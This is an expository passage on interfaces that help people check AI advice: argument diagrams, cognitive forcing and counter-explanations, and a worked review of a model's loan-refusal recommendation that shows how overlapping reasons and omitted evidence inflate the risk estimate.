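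Schröppel suggests that length may have cancelled out any advantage, because the user-centred traces were about three times as long. The experiment also used the model's own mistakes, whereas Zhou and colleagues used planted errors in nearly every solution. A display that helps people find an error they expect may help less when half the answers are right.

### Displaying the argument itself

Mathematical steps either follow or do not, but a loan officer also has to judge how much each reason counts. Vink, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *GroundWork*, describe a system that displays the parts of an argument as a diagram. It uses the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's six roles, which apply to the loan as follows:

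- The *claim* is that the bank should refuse the loan.
- The *grounds* are the evidence, such as two late payments.
- The *warrant* is the rule that makes the grounds relevant, such as "people who recently paid late are more likely to default".
- The *backing* supports the warrant, for instance with the bank's records of past borrowers.
- A *qualifier* limits the claim, perhaps to loans of the size requested.
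- A *rebuttal* states when the claim may fail, such as when the bank recorded the payments wrongly.

A language model extracts these parts from documents and links each to its source. The model can also propose additions, but a person must accept them before they enter the argument. The user can set a piece of evidence aside to see what support remains. In one demonstration, a fictional lawyer sets aside one investigation report and loses half the evidence for a claim.

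A medical demonstration shows why counting supporting items can mislead. The claim is that a redesigned cancer drug helps patients when added to an existing treatment. The system finds sixteen items for the claim and four against, but twelve of the sixteen come from studies in mice. In the clinical trial, 27.7% of patients responded to the combination, compared with 36.0% on the existing treatment alone. The claim depends on the warrant that results in mice carry over to patients, but no document states it. The display marks this warrant as inferred, so the user can question it.

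Another display lists evidence in rows and competing claims in columns. The top rows hold the evidence that best distinguishes the claims. The researchers use it to compare predictions that the United States can or cannot end its shortage of rare-earth magnets within five years. Much of the evidence fits both predictions, so it gives little reason to prefer either.

Vink and colleagues showed the system to four professionals in guided sessions of about an hour. They recognised the parts of an argument from their own work, but each had a different way of deciding how much evidence should count:

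- The lawyer considered which court had made a ruling and how recently. A supreme court ruling could outweigh several from lower courts.
- The immunologist did not treat papers that had not been through peer review as established evidence.
- The consultant looked at whether information was still current, for example when combining a text from 2026 with a diagram from 2019.

One consultant cannot represent a whole profession, but the answers suggest that a diagram of support and attack also needs to show details such as date and authority. The consultant also worried about handing over the organising of documents, because organising them was a way to learn what they contained. The sessions had no comparison group, so they do not show whether GroundWork helps people judge arguments more accurately.

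### Making people think first

*Cognitive forcing* changes the order or pace of a review so that people have to think before they accept advice. A reviewer might have to commit to a decision before seeing the model's answer, look at the evidence first, or wait before responding.

Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested forced pauses and other interventions. People worked through 30 problems with a simulated AI adviser. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's recommendation, made a final decision, learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. Doctors diagnosing invented patients accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower.

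When trust was above 8, one version of the adviser added a *counter-explanation*, which gave one or two reasons why its recommendation might be wrong. Compared with no intervention, this reduced overreliance at those moments by 10–23% and improved final accuracy by 8–20%. Showing counter-explanations every time was less effective, and in one setting people did worse with them than without. People may have stopped reading warnings that appeared on every problem.

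In another version, people with high trust had to wait ten seconds after seeing the recommendation before they could decide. This also reduced overreliance and improved accuracy. Showing "AI is thinking" for ten seconds before the recommendation did not help, but the researchers tried that only when trust was low, so the two delays are not directly comparable. They tested the delays only on science questions. The groups were small, with 30 people each for science questions and 20 each for diagnoses. Everyone answered alone first, so the experiment does not show whether doing so helps.

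A ten-second pause on all 30 problems would add five minutes. Committing to a decision first takes more effort, because the reviewer has to work through the case before getting help. People may also dislike it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. A bank that chose its review screen by staff satisfaction might reject the most effective design.

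### A review of the loan advice

Suppose a loan officer reads the application and writes down a provisional decision before seeing the model's advice to refuse the loan. As before, the three reasons together raise the estimated risk of default from 10% to 50%, and the bank should refuse once the risk exceeds one in seven, or about 14%. The table shows how the estimate changes during the review and what kind of support each step has.

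| Step | Estimated risk of default | Backing |
|---|---|---|
| List the reasons and find each one in the file | 50% | Experiments, with mixed results |
| Mark overlaps | 33% | Reasonable practice |
| Ask what is missing | 11% | Reasonable practice |
| Test the strongest reason | 4% without it | Indirect support from experiments |
| Lower the conclusion or ask for more evidence | Depends on the new evidence | Reasonable practice |

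**Listing the reasons.** The officer writes "late payments", "high debt" and "new job" on separate lines, with "refuse" underneath, and finds the file entry behind each reason. The results on sources and interactive displays support this step. Given Schröppel's null result, though, a neater list may only make checking feel easier.

**Mark overlaps.** The file shows that the high debt consists of the missed instalments, so the officer counts the two reasons as one.

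**Reviewers can ask what is missing.** The model did not mention the applicant's ten years of punctual payments, which bring the estimate down to 11%, below the level at which the bank should refuse. It also did not explain why a smaller loan would be too risky. Park and colleagues found that people often overlook omissions. This is a good reason to ask what is missing, but it does not show that asking helps people find omissions.

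**Testing the strongest reason.** Without the late payments, the debt no longer counts as a reason either, and only the new job is left. The case for refusal therefore depends on whether the late payments happened and what caused them. The officer checks the payment records and looks for an innocent explanation, such as a failed bank transfer. The results on counter-explanations partly support this step, although the AI supplied the objections in that experiment. Reviewers may also disagree about which reason is strongest. When Lim and colleagues asked people which step led most directly to an answer, agreement was low in every format (alpha between 0.11 and 0.37).

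**Reviewers can weaken the conclusion or ask for more evidence.** At 11%, the applicant is barely riskier than average, so the stated reasons no longer justify refusal. The officer could change the conclusion to "slightly above-average risk" and consider approving the loan or offering a smaller one. But asking for recent bank statements would be better, because the estimate treats the late payments and the ten punctual years as independent, and someone who suddenly misses two payments after ten good years may have just lost income. If the statements show that, refusal could be right, and the officer would have a better reason for it than the three the model gave.
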